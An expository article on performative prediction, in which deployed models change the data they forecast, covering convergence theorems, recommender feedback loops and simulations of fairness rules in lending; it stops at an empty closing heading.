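# Feedback between deployed AI and society: performative prediction and related dynamical models

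## How a prediction can change what it predicts

Performative prediction occurs when deploying a model changes the distribution of the data that the model has to predict. For example, banks, hospitals and navigation services act on forecasts about people, or publish them, and people then behave differently. Textbook machine learning instead assumes that past and future data come from one fixed distribution of cases and outcomes, so a model that fits yesterday's data should also fit tomorrow's.

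*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, opens with a simplified example of a self-fulfilling prediction. A bank's model rates an applicant as a high default risk, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts, by contrast, tend to be self-negating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert. The navigation service shows a small road as the fastest way home, so many drivers take it and the road jams.

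*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) shows that medical predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A forecast of likely death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The model behind this second forecast is awkward to evaluate, because it is marked wrong whenever the follow-up care works.

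### The loop in control terms

Engineers draw such arrangements as boxes joined by arrows, where a box is a system and an arrow is a signal. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses these diagrams for models that inform decisions. In an open loop, signals run one way, from the applicant's features to the forecast to the decision. In a closed loop, the system's output changes the input it later receives. The bank's loop is closed only when the borrower's default enters the data for the next model. Otherwise, the forecast still hurts the borrower, but its effect never reaches the bank's model.

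In control engineering, a closed loop consists of a controller and the system it acts on, such as a thermostat and a room. Here the system is society, and the controller is the model together with its retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to data produced under the previous one. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop this way. An AI system sends out credit scores or suggestions, users respond according to their private circumstances with some randomness, and after a delay their pooled responses are used to retrain the model.

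Two more terms from the same tradition are state and fixed point. The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment and, with its inputs, determine what comes next. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which position and velocity are enough, given the forces on the car. A fixed point is a state that the loop maps back to itself, so it stays the same from one round to the next. A room is at a fixed point when the heating exactly replaces the heat the room loses.

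The analogy is loose, because an engineer can write down how a room warms up, but nobody can do the same for borrowers. Modellers learn about borrowers from data, and Zhou and colleagues point out that those data come from the running system, which can't be tested across a wide range of conditions. Worse, a new signal to the users can invalidate the old model of them, since no earlier data contain their response to it.

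People also react to the rule itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that loan applicants may change their payment patterns once they know a model is scoring them, and the correlations the bank relied on then disappear. Unlike a thermostat, which has a set temperature, a lending model has no target for the credit market it affects. Its loss function measures only prediction error, which can be low even in a bad credit market. For systems that learn by acting and collecting rewards, Gilbert and colleagues observe that choosing what to optimise often amounts to making public policy.

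### The argument of 1928 and the answer of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument that a forecast published with authority causes economic activity, which alters the outcome. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes on the train to Dover, pursued by Moriarty. If Holmes rides to the end, Moriarty will be waiting, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning continues without end.

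Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which studied prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year in a study of election forecasts. They granted that a public forecast changes events, but asked whether some forecast could still come true.

The forecast ŷ and the outcome y are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the response function R gives the outcome that each forecast causes, y = R(ŷ). A public forecast is correct when R(ŷ) = ŷ, so that the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero. The gap cannot be negative at ŷ = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at ŷ = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous (has no jumps), then by the intermediate value theorem the gap is zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

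Suppose voters drift towards the underdog, so that when a pollster forecasts a vote share of ŷ for the leading candidate, the candidate receives 0.66 − 0.2ŷ. If the pollster announces 0.60, the candidate receives 0.54, whereas a forecast of 0.55 turns out to be correct.

So Morgenstern's argument fails as a proof of impossibility. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist but never be found. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to markets under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

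There may also be no correct forecast if the outcome jumps abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, if a road fills completely whenever forecast congestion is below 0.5 and empties completely otherwise, no single forecast is correct, because a forecast below 0.5 leads to congestion of 1 and any other forecast leads to congestion of 0.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, both overall and within many chosen groups, even when outcomes respond discontinuously to the forecast. The result covers cases where forecasts affect outcomes but not people's features, and it allows the forecaster to randomise. In the example of the road whose response jumps, the forecaster could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The average forecast would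 be 0.5 and the road would be full half the time, so the averages would match even though each forecast would miss its outcome by about 0.5.

### The basic definitions

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several ways machine learning differs from the 1954 setting. One model makes many predictions about individuals instead of a single forecast about the whole economy. Those predictions can change people's features as well as their outcomes. The model also comes from a limited family, so it may not fit the data perfectly even when nobody reacts to it.

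A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) is the function that gives the data distribution resulting from deploying the model with parameters θ. It combines all the ways a model affects people without describing any of them. Deploying the same model always gives the same distribution, whatever came before, so in this basic framework the deployed model is the whole state of the loop. This is a strong simplification for lending, where a borrower's default last year can affect this year's application.

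Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

θPO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data its own deployment produces:

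θPS minimises Risk(θ, D(θPS)) over θ.

In the formula for stability, the distribution is fixed while we search over models, whereas in the formula for optimality it changes with the model. Each round of retraining solves only the first kind of problem, with the distribution fixed. In the exact version of retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, each new model minimises the risk on the distribution that the previous model produced. Stable models are the fixed points of this procedure.

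The sensitivity ε is an upper limit on how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work (probability times distance carried) needed to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is zero, deploying the model does not change the distribution, and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

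### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin example to distinguish stability from optimality. Each toss comes with a visible label X, either 1 or −1. The model forecasts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's bias without the forecast's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0.

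Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. For X = 1 the forecast is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Whoever retrains on data gathered under θ will match the new forecast to that chance, so

θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.2θ.

Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. The distance to 0.25 shrinks to a fifth each round. In general, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε). Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a much wider class of loops with the same structure, in which each new predictor is the sum of a fixed part that does not depend on the model and a multiple of the last predictor. Whether such a loop settles depends on the size of that multiple, among other conditions.

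The optimum lies elsewhere, at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333.

| Deployed θ | Forecast for X = 1 | True chance for X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, even though its forecast is off by almost seven percentage points and the stable model's is exactly right. Expected squared loss is the sum of the forecast's squared error and the variance of the coin flip, which is p(1 − p) when the true chance is p. The stable model has no forecast error, so its loss is just the variance, 0.1875. The optimal model's squared error is 0.0044, but its exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from even odds, which lowers the variance to 0.1789 and brings the total loss to 0.1833.

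A negative ε makes the coin self-negating, like traffic. With ε = −0.2, retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, which fall alternately above and below the stable point of 0.167. The optimum is now 0.143, below the stable point, because an understated forecast provokes less counter-reaction and so leaves the coin more predictable.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple identity to separate the two ways of lowering the loss. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

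PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the replacement's loss on today's data, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by shifting the data. Making it negative is steering, which reduces prediction error by changing the outcomes instead of learning to predict them better.

In the coin example, suppose the optimal model θ replaces the stable model φ. On the data produced while φ is in use, θ has a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than φ's. Deploying θ then changes the data, which lowers its loss by 0.0111, so it ends up with a loss 0.0042 lower than φ's.

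Now read heads as default and X = 1 as the mark of a risky applicant. The bank with the lowest prediction error tells risky applicants that they are worse risks than they are, and more of them default as a result. Nothing in the loss function counts that against the bank. (How far a real firm can push people like this is its performative power, which researchers have tried to measure.)

The stable model also influences the outcomes it predicts. When θ = 0, the model forecasts even odds for everyone, and 70% of the risky applicants default. Under the stable model, 75% of them default, exactly as it forecasts. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would find them perfect and, as Perdomo warns of such predictors, might conclude that the model had no influence.

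A firm can use its own records to check whether its model is stable. It fits the best model to data collected under the current one and checks whether the two match. It can't test for optimality in this way, because those data don't show what would happen under a model it has never deployed. A bank at θ = 0.25 that only retrains will therefore stay there. Even if it tried 0.333 for a round, retraining would bring it back to 0.267 and then 0.253.

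The same gap between honest and high-scoring forecasts appears in AI safety research. A proper scoring rule, such as squared loss, gives forecasters the best expected score for stating their true beliefs, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. According to discussion of the essay *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* on the Alignment Forum, a site for such research, the gap arises because forecasters are rewarded both for accuracy and for making the outcome more predictable.

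In the coin example, the stable model comes within 0.005 of the best achievable loss, a gap that a bank might ignore. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can match outcomes on average in every group that is checked and still have the highest possible performative risk. In the simplest case, announcing a probability p makes the outcome's probability p. Announcing 0.5 for everyone is then correct but gives a loss of 0.25, the highest of any announcement. Announcing 1 for everyone is also correct and gives a loss of zero. Retraining would leave either forecast unchanged.

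## Theorems on when the loop settles and when it diverges

In the coin example, each round of retraining brought the model closer to one stable value. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this always happens if people respond weakly enough to the model, and they work out how weak the response has to be.

### Conditions for convergence

Their theorem places two conditions on the loss function. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the model's parameters θ, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point. It must also be β-jointly smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β when either θ or a data point moves by one unit.

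The remaining condition is that people's sensitivity to the model, ε, is below γ/β. Exactly one stable model then exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares two deployed models, A and B, that are a distance r apart. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most εr. Joint smoothness then means that the slopes of the average loss on A's data and the average loss on B's data differ by at most βεr at the same θ. Retraining on A's data leads to the minimum of A's loss, where its slope is zero, so the slope of B's loss at that point is at most βεr. Since the slope of B's loss grows by at least γ per unit of distance from its own minimum, the two minima are at most εβr/γ apart. If B is the stable model, retraining leaves it in place and moves A towards it.

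Suppose β/γ = 4 and ε = 0.1. The factor is 0.4, so five rounds leave about 1% of the original distance. The guarantee does not apply if ε is 0.25 or more.

This version of the theorem assumes that the firm sees the whole data distribution in every round. For a firm that sees only samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below half the previous limit, retraining very probably gets within a chosen distance of the stable model. The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions in the data. With ten dimensions, halving the chosen distance multiplies that number by 1,024.

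Retraining can fail completely when people's response jumps. One of the paper's examples works like the road that fills whenever forecast congestion is below one half. The model is a single forecast θ, and the loss is squared error. The outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. A firm that deploys θ = 1 sees an outcome of 0 and retrains to θ = 0. It then sees an outcome of 1 and returns to θ = 1, so its forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Every forecast has the maximum loss of 1, whereas keeping θ at one half would give a loss of 0.25. No finite ε describes this response, because an arbitrarily small step across one half moves the outcome by a full unit.

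Real decisions often involve such jumps. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a cut-off. A tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student gets help. Across a large school system the jumps may average out, since a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cut-off.

If the loss lacks curvature, retraining may fail to settle even when the response is smooth and very weak. Suppose θ ranges from −1 to 1, deploying θ produces the outcome εθ, and a model's loss is β times the outcome times its own θ. When the deployed θ is positive, the best model for the resulting data is −1, and when it is negative, the best model is 1. Retraining from any nonzero θ therefore alternates between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, although a stable model exists at 0.

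### How good a stable model is

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every performatively optimal one. L, the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If people barely react to the model, ε is small and the stable models are close to the performatively optimal ones.

The bound can also be too loose to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome z is εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −1 to 1. The best model for the data produced under θ is 0.8θ, so retraining shrinks θ by a fifth each round and converges to 0. But substituting z = 0.8θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.3θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model available,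 and if a firm started at θ = 1, its loss would rise every round. The bound still holds, because it allows a distance of 1.6 and no model is more than 1 away from the stable one.

The same thing happens in this example whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The loss is unusual because it rewards a large θ with the same sign as the outcome and doesn't measure forecasting error. But a stable forecast can also have the highest possible loss under ordinary squared error, as in the earlier case where announcing even odds made the odds even.

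Perdomo proves that forecasts which match outcomes closely enough across groups are stable, without requiring a bound on ε. So if only outcomes react to the forecasts and the forecaster may randomise, stability is achievable even when outcomes respond discontinuously. However, stability is little evidence that the forecasts are good.

Miller and colleagues propose finding the optimum directly by estimating how the data respond to different models, then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. This requires data from more than one deployed model. They also show when the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so standard search methods can find its minimum. Under an extra condition on how the data respond to blends of two models, the risk has this shape whenever ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining.

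Firms often try a model on some people before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how far results from such a sample carry over to the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them.

To illustrate their bounds, they used records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. They treated these changes as responses to a model that assigns job training. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss on the wider population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30, of which the 3% who changed account for 0.29. For comparison, predicting a 50% probability for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. The bound widens as more people change, so a job centre that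 helps more clients gets a weaker guarantee about the model's loss on new ones.

### Memory and competing learners

These theorems assume a distribution map with no memory, but borrowers have credit histories. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, which takes the current distribution and the deployed model and gives the next distribution. Their ε limits how strongly each input affects the next distribution. They prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, so for β/γ = 4 the limit on ε falls from 0.25 without memory to 0.2.

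They also show that the stricter limit is needed, using an example in which β equals γ. The next outcome is 1 + ε × (current outcome) + εθ, where the ε × (current outcome) part is the memory term. Retraining sets θ equal to the current outcome, so the two ε terms add up and the next model is 1 + 2εθ. With ε = 0.6, retraining from θ = 1 gives 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and θ keeps growing. Without the memory term, the next model would be 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining would settle at 2.5.

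Delay alone is less harmful. If some groups react to the current model and others to models from earlier rounds, retraining still converges under the original limit, but more slowly.

Memory also makes "optimal" harder to define, because a model's loss now depends on the population's history. Brown and colleagues define the optimum as the model with the lowest loss once the population has settled under it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this definition considers only strategies that deploy a single model throughout. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption that the population settles and lets the data depend on the entire history of deployed models. A sequence of models then counts as stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

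Another objection is that banks and hedge funds rarely act alone. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners who forecast the same outcome, where each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. Each learner takes a step towards lower loss on the latest data, scaled by a fixed learning rate, rather than retraining fully. A given group of learners converges to the stable model, which in this setting is also optimal, if their learning rates are small enough.

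For any fixed learning rate, however, a large enough combined influence produces chaos. Some pairs of starting points then lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Each learner corrects its error as if it alone were moving the outcome, but all of them move it at once, so together they overshoot. In one simulation with a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, the model never settled.

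An influence of 14 means that when the forecasts move by one unit, the outcome moves 14 units in the opposite direction. That is an extreme assumption, and Piliouras and Yu use hedge funds as an illustration without measuring any market. Their result is more useful as a warning that a learning rate that is safe today can become unsafe when competitors enter, since no single firm controls how many enter.

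Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify that a real population has a fixed transition map, let alone to measure how sensitive that map is. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world's response is mild.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject equilibrium as a goal. Drawing on years of work on models for governments, they argue that a model, its operators and the institution around it all change together, so any optimum changes while people search for it. They call for "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking" and would judge a model by whether it improves on what the organisation does now.

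They are right that convergence is a poor measure of success, as the mathematical example of Miller and colleagues shows. But the feedback loop also complicates their own test, because once a model has replaced the old practice everywhere, nobody can observe how the old practice would be doing unless some offices keep it for comparison. The theorems are still useful as warnings, since they identify conditions under which frequent retraining makes forecasts worse.

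### Recommendations and runaway interests

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study what happens to the user rather than whether the model settles. They represent the state as the user's interest in each item, μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. The system shows some items, the user clicks or doesn't, and the user's interest in each item shown then changes.

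In the simplest version of the model, one item appears repeatedly, and each showing turns the interest μ into (1 + k)μ + b. The arithmetic is the same as for retraining. If 1 + k lies between −1 and 1, the interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, the interest moves away from that point exponentially.

Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from where it began has no upper bound over time, even if it keeps coming back. It is strongly degenerate if that distance goes to infinity.

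Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy is certain under mild conditions when the system shows an item endlessly and the user's interest in it changes partly at random. The conditions require that the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level. A long enough run of moves in one direction will then take the interest out of any given range. Such a run may be very unlikely at any one time, but it eventually happens because the system never stops showing the item.

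These conditions don't restrict which way the interest usually moves. In the paper's simulation, it can tend away from zero or back towards it, depending on the item. The user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is one half at μ = 0. A click changes the interest by δ, a number specific to the item, and a failure to click changes it by −δ. If δ is positive, greater interest makes a click more likely, and each click increases the interest further. If δ is negative, each click reduces the interest, as when someone tires of a song, and the interest usually drifts back towards zero.

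The weak theorem covers both kinds of item. But with δ = −0.01, the interest is within about 0.3 of zero nearly all the time, and it would take more than 10²² showings on average to go from zero to 1. Weak degeneracy alone is therefore very little evidence of an echo chamber.

Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps be bounded and that the interest rise on average by at least some fixed amount when it is high and fall by at least that amount when it is low. Jiang and colleagues state that every item in their simulation meets these conditions, but only items with a positive δ do. They drew δ uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01, so about half the items don't meet them.

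The simulation is still informative because it measures how fast interests move. The system chose 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged 30 runs for each of five algorithms. They measured speed as the distance of all interests from their starting values, divided by the number of steps.

| Speed of degeneration | Algorithm | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ |
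| 2 | Oracle | Those that interest the user most now |
| 3 | Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates, each drawn at random from the range its record makes plausible |
| 4 | UCB (upper confidence bound) | Any never shown before, then those with the best click rates plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
| Slowest | Random | Any five |

The Oracle does more damage than the algorithms that have to learn the user's interests because it has perfect knowledge of them. It shows the items the user is most likely to click, and the clicks raise the user's interest in those items, so it shows them again. Thompson sampling and UCB sometimes show other items to learn about them. With random choice, an item appears on average in only one step out of 20, so over 5,000 steps the user's interest in it can move by at most about 2.5, compared with 50 for an item shown at every step.

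However, this measure overstates the change in behaviour. At an interest of 5, the user already clicks more than 99% of the time, so further growth in interest barely changes behaviour.

Exploration can speed up or slow down degeneration. When the researchers added a little random noise to the Oracle's scores, degeneration sped up. Without noise, the Oracle tends to keep showing items that happened to start with high scores, even if clicks raise those scores only slowly. A little noise leads it to show items whose scores grow faster, and it then keeps showing those. Larger amounts of noise spread the showings over many items and slow degeneration down.

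A larger fixed pool of items slowed degeneration under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling, but sped it up under both oracles, which had more fast-growing items to find. When the pool was allowed to grow during runs of 10,000 steps, interests still degenerated under both oracles. Under Thompson sampling, they stopped degenerating only when the pool grew in proportion to time, while for Random and UCB, growth with the square root of time appeared to be enough.

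The result for Random is partly due to the length of the runs. In 10,000 steps, Random shows each original item about 500 times if the pool is fixed, about 130 times with square-root growth and about 6 times with proportional growth. With square-root growth, the number of times each item is shown still increases without limit, so the interest would eventually diverge too.

Proportional growth makes a firm cap possible. In the simulation, this growth adds five new items for every five shown, so a system could show each item only once. A video platform might manage that with individual videos, but Jiang and colleagues also count categories as items, and no platform can find five new categories for every five recommendations.

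## Simulations of lending and of reliance on language models

Simulations of lending can track borrowers as well as the bank's model. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used one to test whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group improve that group's credit scores. The simulation covers a single round, in which the bank lends to every applicant whose score is above a threshold. Borrowers' scores then rise if they repay and fall if they default, while rejected applicants' scores stay the same.

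### One round of lending

Suppose the bank gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so the borrower breaks even at about 67%. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would gain 7.5 points on average, but the bank would lose 0.5 on average, so it refuses the loan. At a 50% chance, a loan lowers the borrower's score by 37.5 points on average.

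Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that gets loans. The bank accepts the best applicants first, so the curve rises while the next borrower's chance of repaying is above 67%, then falls. As an example, group A consists of four equal quarters, whose members have repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%.

| Share of group A that gets loans | Average score change in group A | Region of the curve |
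|---|---|---|
| 25% | +13.1 | Where a profit-maximising bank stops |
| 50% | +15.0 | Improvement on profit maximisation |
| 75% | +5.6 | Relative harm: a smaller gain than under profit maximisation |
| 100% | −15.0 | Active harm: the average score falls |

Profit maximisation causes no active harm here because the bank willingly lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 80%, which is more than enough to keep the borrower's score from falling on average. Liu and colleagues assume that banks generally need a higher chance of repayment than borrowers do, since a bank loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays. The assumption fails for a lender that charges very high interest. If the lender earned as much from repayment as it lost from default, it would break even at a 50% chance of repayment and would profit from loans that lower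 borrowers' scores on average.

The paper compares profit maximisation with two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates in both groups. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning the bank must lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Under either rule the bank still maximises profit, so the result for group A depends on the other group and on each group's size.

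Suppose three quarters of group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 30% chance, and A makes up 20% of applicants. With no rule, the bank lends to 25% of A and 75% of B. Under demographic parity, its most profitable common rate is 75%, because turning away some of B's many good borrowers would cost it more than the bad loans in A. Group A's average gain falls from 13.1 points with no rule to 5.6. Under equal opportunity, the bank lends to 50% of A and about 56% of B, which reaches two thirds of the future repayers in each group, and A's average gain is 15 points.

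Group A can fare worse when it is smaller. If everyone in B had a 90% chance of repaying and A made up only 10% of applicants, a bank bound by demographic parity would lend to everyone, and A's average score would fall by 15 points. If A made up 40% of applicants in the original example, bad loans to A would cost the bank more in total, so it would lend to 50% of each group, and A's average score would rise by 15 points.

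Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of A have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while half of B have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance. If a profit-maximising bank lends only to people with a 90% chance, it lends to 89% of the people in A who would repay and 60% of those in B. If A is a minority, the cheapest way to equalise these two rates is to cut lending in A from 30% of the group to about 20%. Demographic parity never has this effect when the bank already lends to a smaller share of A than of B.

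These calculations assume that the bank reads the scores correctly. If it systematically underestimates group A's scores, it lends too little to A, and a fairness rule can raise lending further before it does harm. For example, if the bank thought that A's applicants with a 90% chance of repaying had only a 70% chance, it would lend to nobody in A. A rule that made it lend to the top quarter of the group would then raise the group's average score by 13.1 points.

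Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the fairness rules and choosing the loans that raise A's average score the most, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the first example, the bank would lend to the top half of A and lose all its profit from that group. The proposal only works if the bank knows how loans change scores, which is the hardest part of the model to establish.

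They tested the model on real score distributions, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic people and set the Black share of the population at 18%. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned it, demographic parity caused active harm to the Black group. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation changed that group's average score by similar amounts and caused no active harm. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repayment earned it, none of the three policies caused active harm. This is probably because such a bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it also lends less to white applicants, and the common lending rate under parity is therefore lower.

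The repayment rates in this test come from records, but the score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default are assumptions, and the finding about parity depends on them. If a default lowered the borrower's score by only 75 points, the expected change in score would be zero at a 50% chance of repayment, and some loans now counted as harmful would count as helpful. The test therefore shows that parity could do harm given real score distributions, but not that it has harmed any borrowers.

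### A hundred rounds

A team at Google that included Alexander D'Amour and Hansa Srinivasan extended the lending problem to 100 steps, so that each decision changed the scores the bank would see later. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the results and the team's free software for building such simulations. One reason to simulate is that a bank has no repayment records for the people it rejected, so a test on past data can't show how they would have fared.

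One simulated bank maximised profit, and another did so under an equal opportunity constraint. The second bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, which received significantly more loans as a result. But the group's credit scores also fell further than under the first bank, and the gap between the groups grew wider.

Whether the rule helped depends on the measure of welfare. Someone who counts access to credit will favour equal opportunity, and someone who counts credit scores will favour profit maximisation. A simulation can't determine which measure to use. The model also contains only loans and scores, so it leaves out what borrowers used the extra loans for, which matters because a loan for a training course may be worth a lower score.

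The Google team also found that two groups can have equal true positive rates at every step but unequal rates over the whole period. Suppose a bank lends to 50% of creditworthy applicants in the first year and 90% in the second, in both groups. One group has 100 creditworthy applicants in each year, so 140 of its 200 get loans, or 70%. The other has 150 in the first year and 50 in the second, so 120 of its 200 get loans, or 60%. The second group's rate is lower because more of its creditworthy applicants applied in the year when the bank approved fewer of them. An auditor would find a violation only by pooling the two years.

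According to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*, the developers caution that their environments aren't meant to be highly realistic and that the best policies in them may not work elsewhere. The pooling problem follows from arithmetic alone and can arise for any real lender. The wider score gap is less certain because it depends on how the simulation changes scores after repayment and default.

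### Applicants who respond to the model

In the lending problem, a loan changes how likely the borrower is to repay the next one. Perdomo and colleagues instead simulated applicants who change only what the bank sees. The simulation used records with ten features for each of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could alter three of these features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they held.

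If the bank's model gives a feature the weight θ in predicting default, every applicant shifts that feature by −εθ, which lowers their predicted risk without making them more likely to repay. This shift best balances a lower predicted risk against the effort of changing, which the researchers assume grows with the square of the shift. A larger ε means that changing the feature takes less effort.

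The bank then retrained its model on the altered features, round after round. For small values of ε, the model settled within a few rounds, and for large values it never did. In a version with only two features, the model settled close to the performatively optimal one when ε was small and swung back and forth when ε was large.

The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below γ/β, which is at most 0.027 here, and ε = 0.01 was the only tested value that met this condition. The researchers also simulated a bank that took one small step towards lower loss in each round instead of retraining fully. None of the tested values met the theorem's condition for this method, but the model still converged when ε was small. Missing the condition therefore doesn't mean that a bank's retraining will fail to converge.

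The failures provide little evidence about real applicants, because the large values of ε imply absurd behaviour. One run used ε = 80. The researchers had scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so a weight of 0.1 on a feature would make every applicant change that feature by eight standard deviations.

Over longer periods, people may also change how hard they try to qualify. Xueru Zhang and colleagues studied the long-term effects in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* (2020). Acceptance can give people a "leg-up", because a loan or a university place helps them become better qualified, or it can weaken their motivation to qualify. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, the researchers found that fairness rules help only when the leg-up is the stronger effect, and can otherwise reinforce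 the existing gap.

Liu et al. (2020) modelled a feedback loop in which an institution overlooks a group's qualified members, so fewer people in that group invest in qualifications. The institution then updates its model on the new population and may become even worse at recognising the qualified members who remain. The study found that subsidising the cost of qualifying, such as school tuition, raises the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the long run.

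So easier acceptance might make people try less or try more. We can't determine from the models which effect is stronger in a given market, because that requires data on how people respond to being accepted or rejected.

Rejected applicants may also give up. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the bank treats their peers. Such dropout can mislead anyone monitoring a lender. Suppose a bank accepts 60 of 100 creditworthy applicants and the other 40 never return. If it accepts the same 60 the next year, its true positive rate rises from 60% to 100%, although nobody new has received a loan.

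### When a fairer rule also pays the bank

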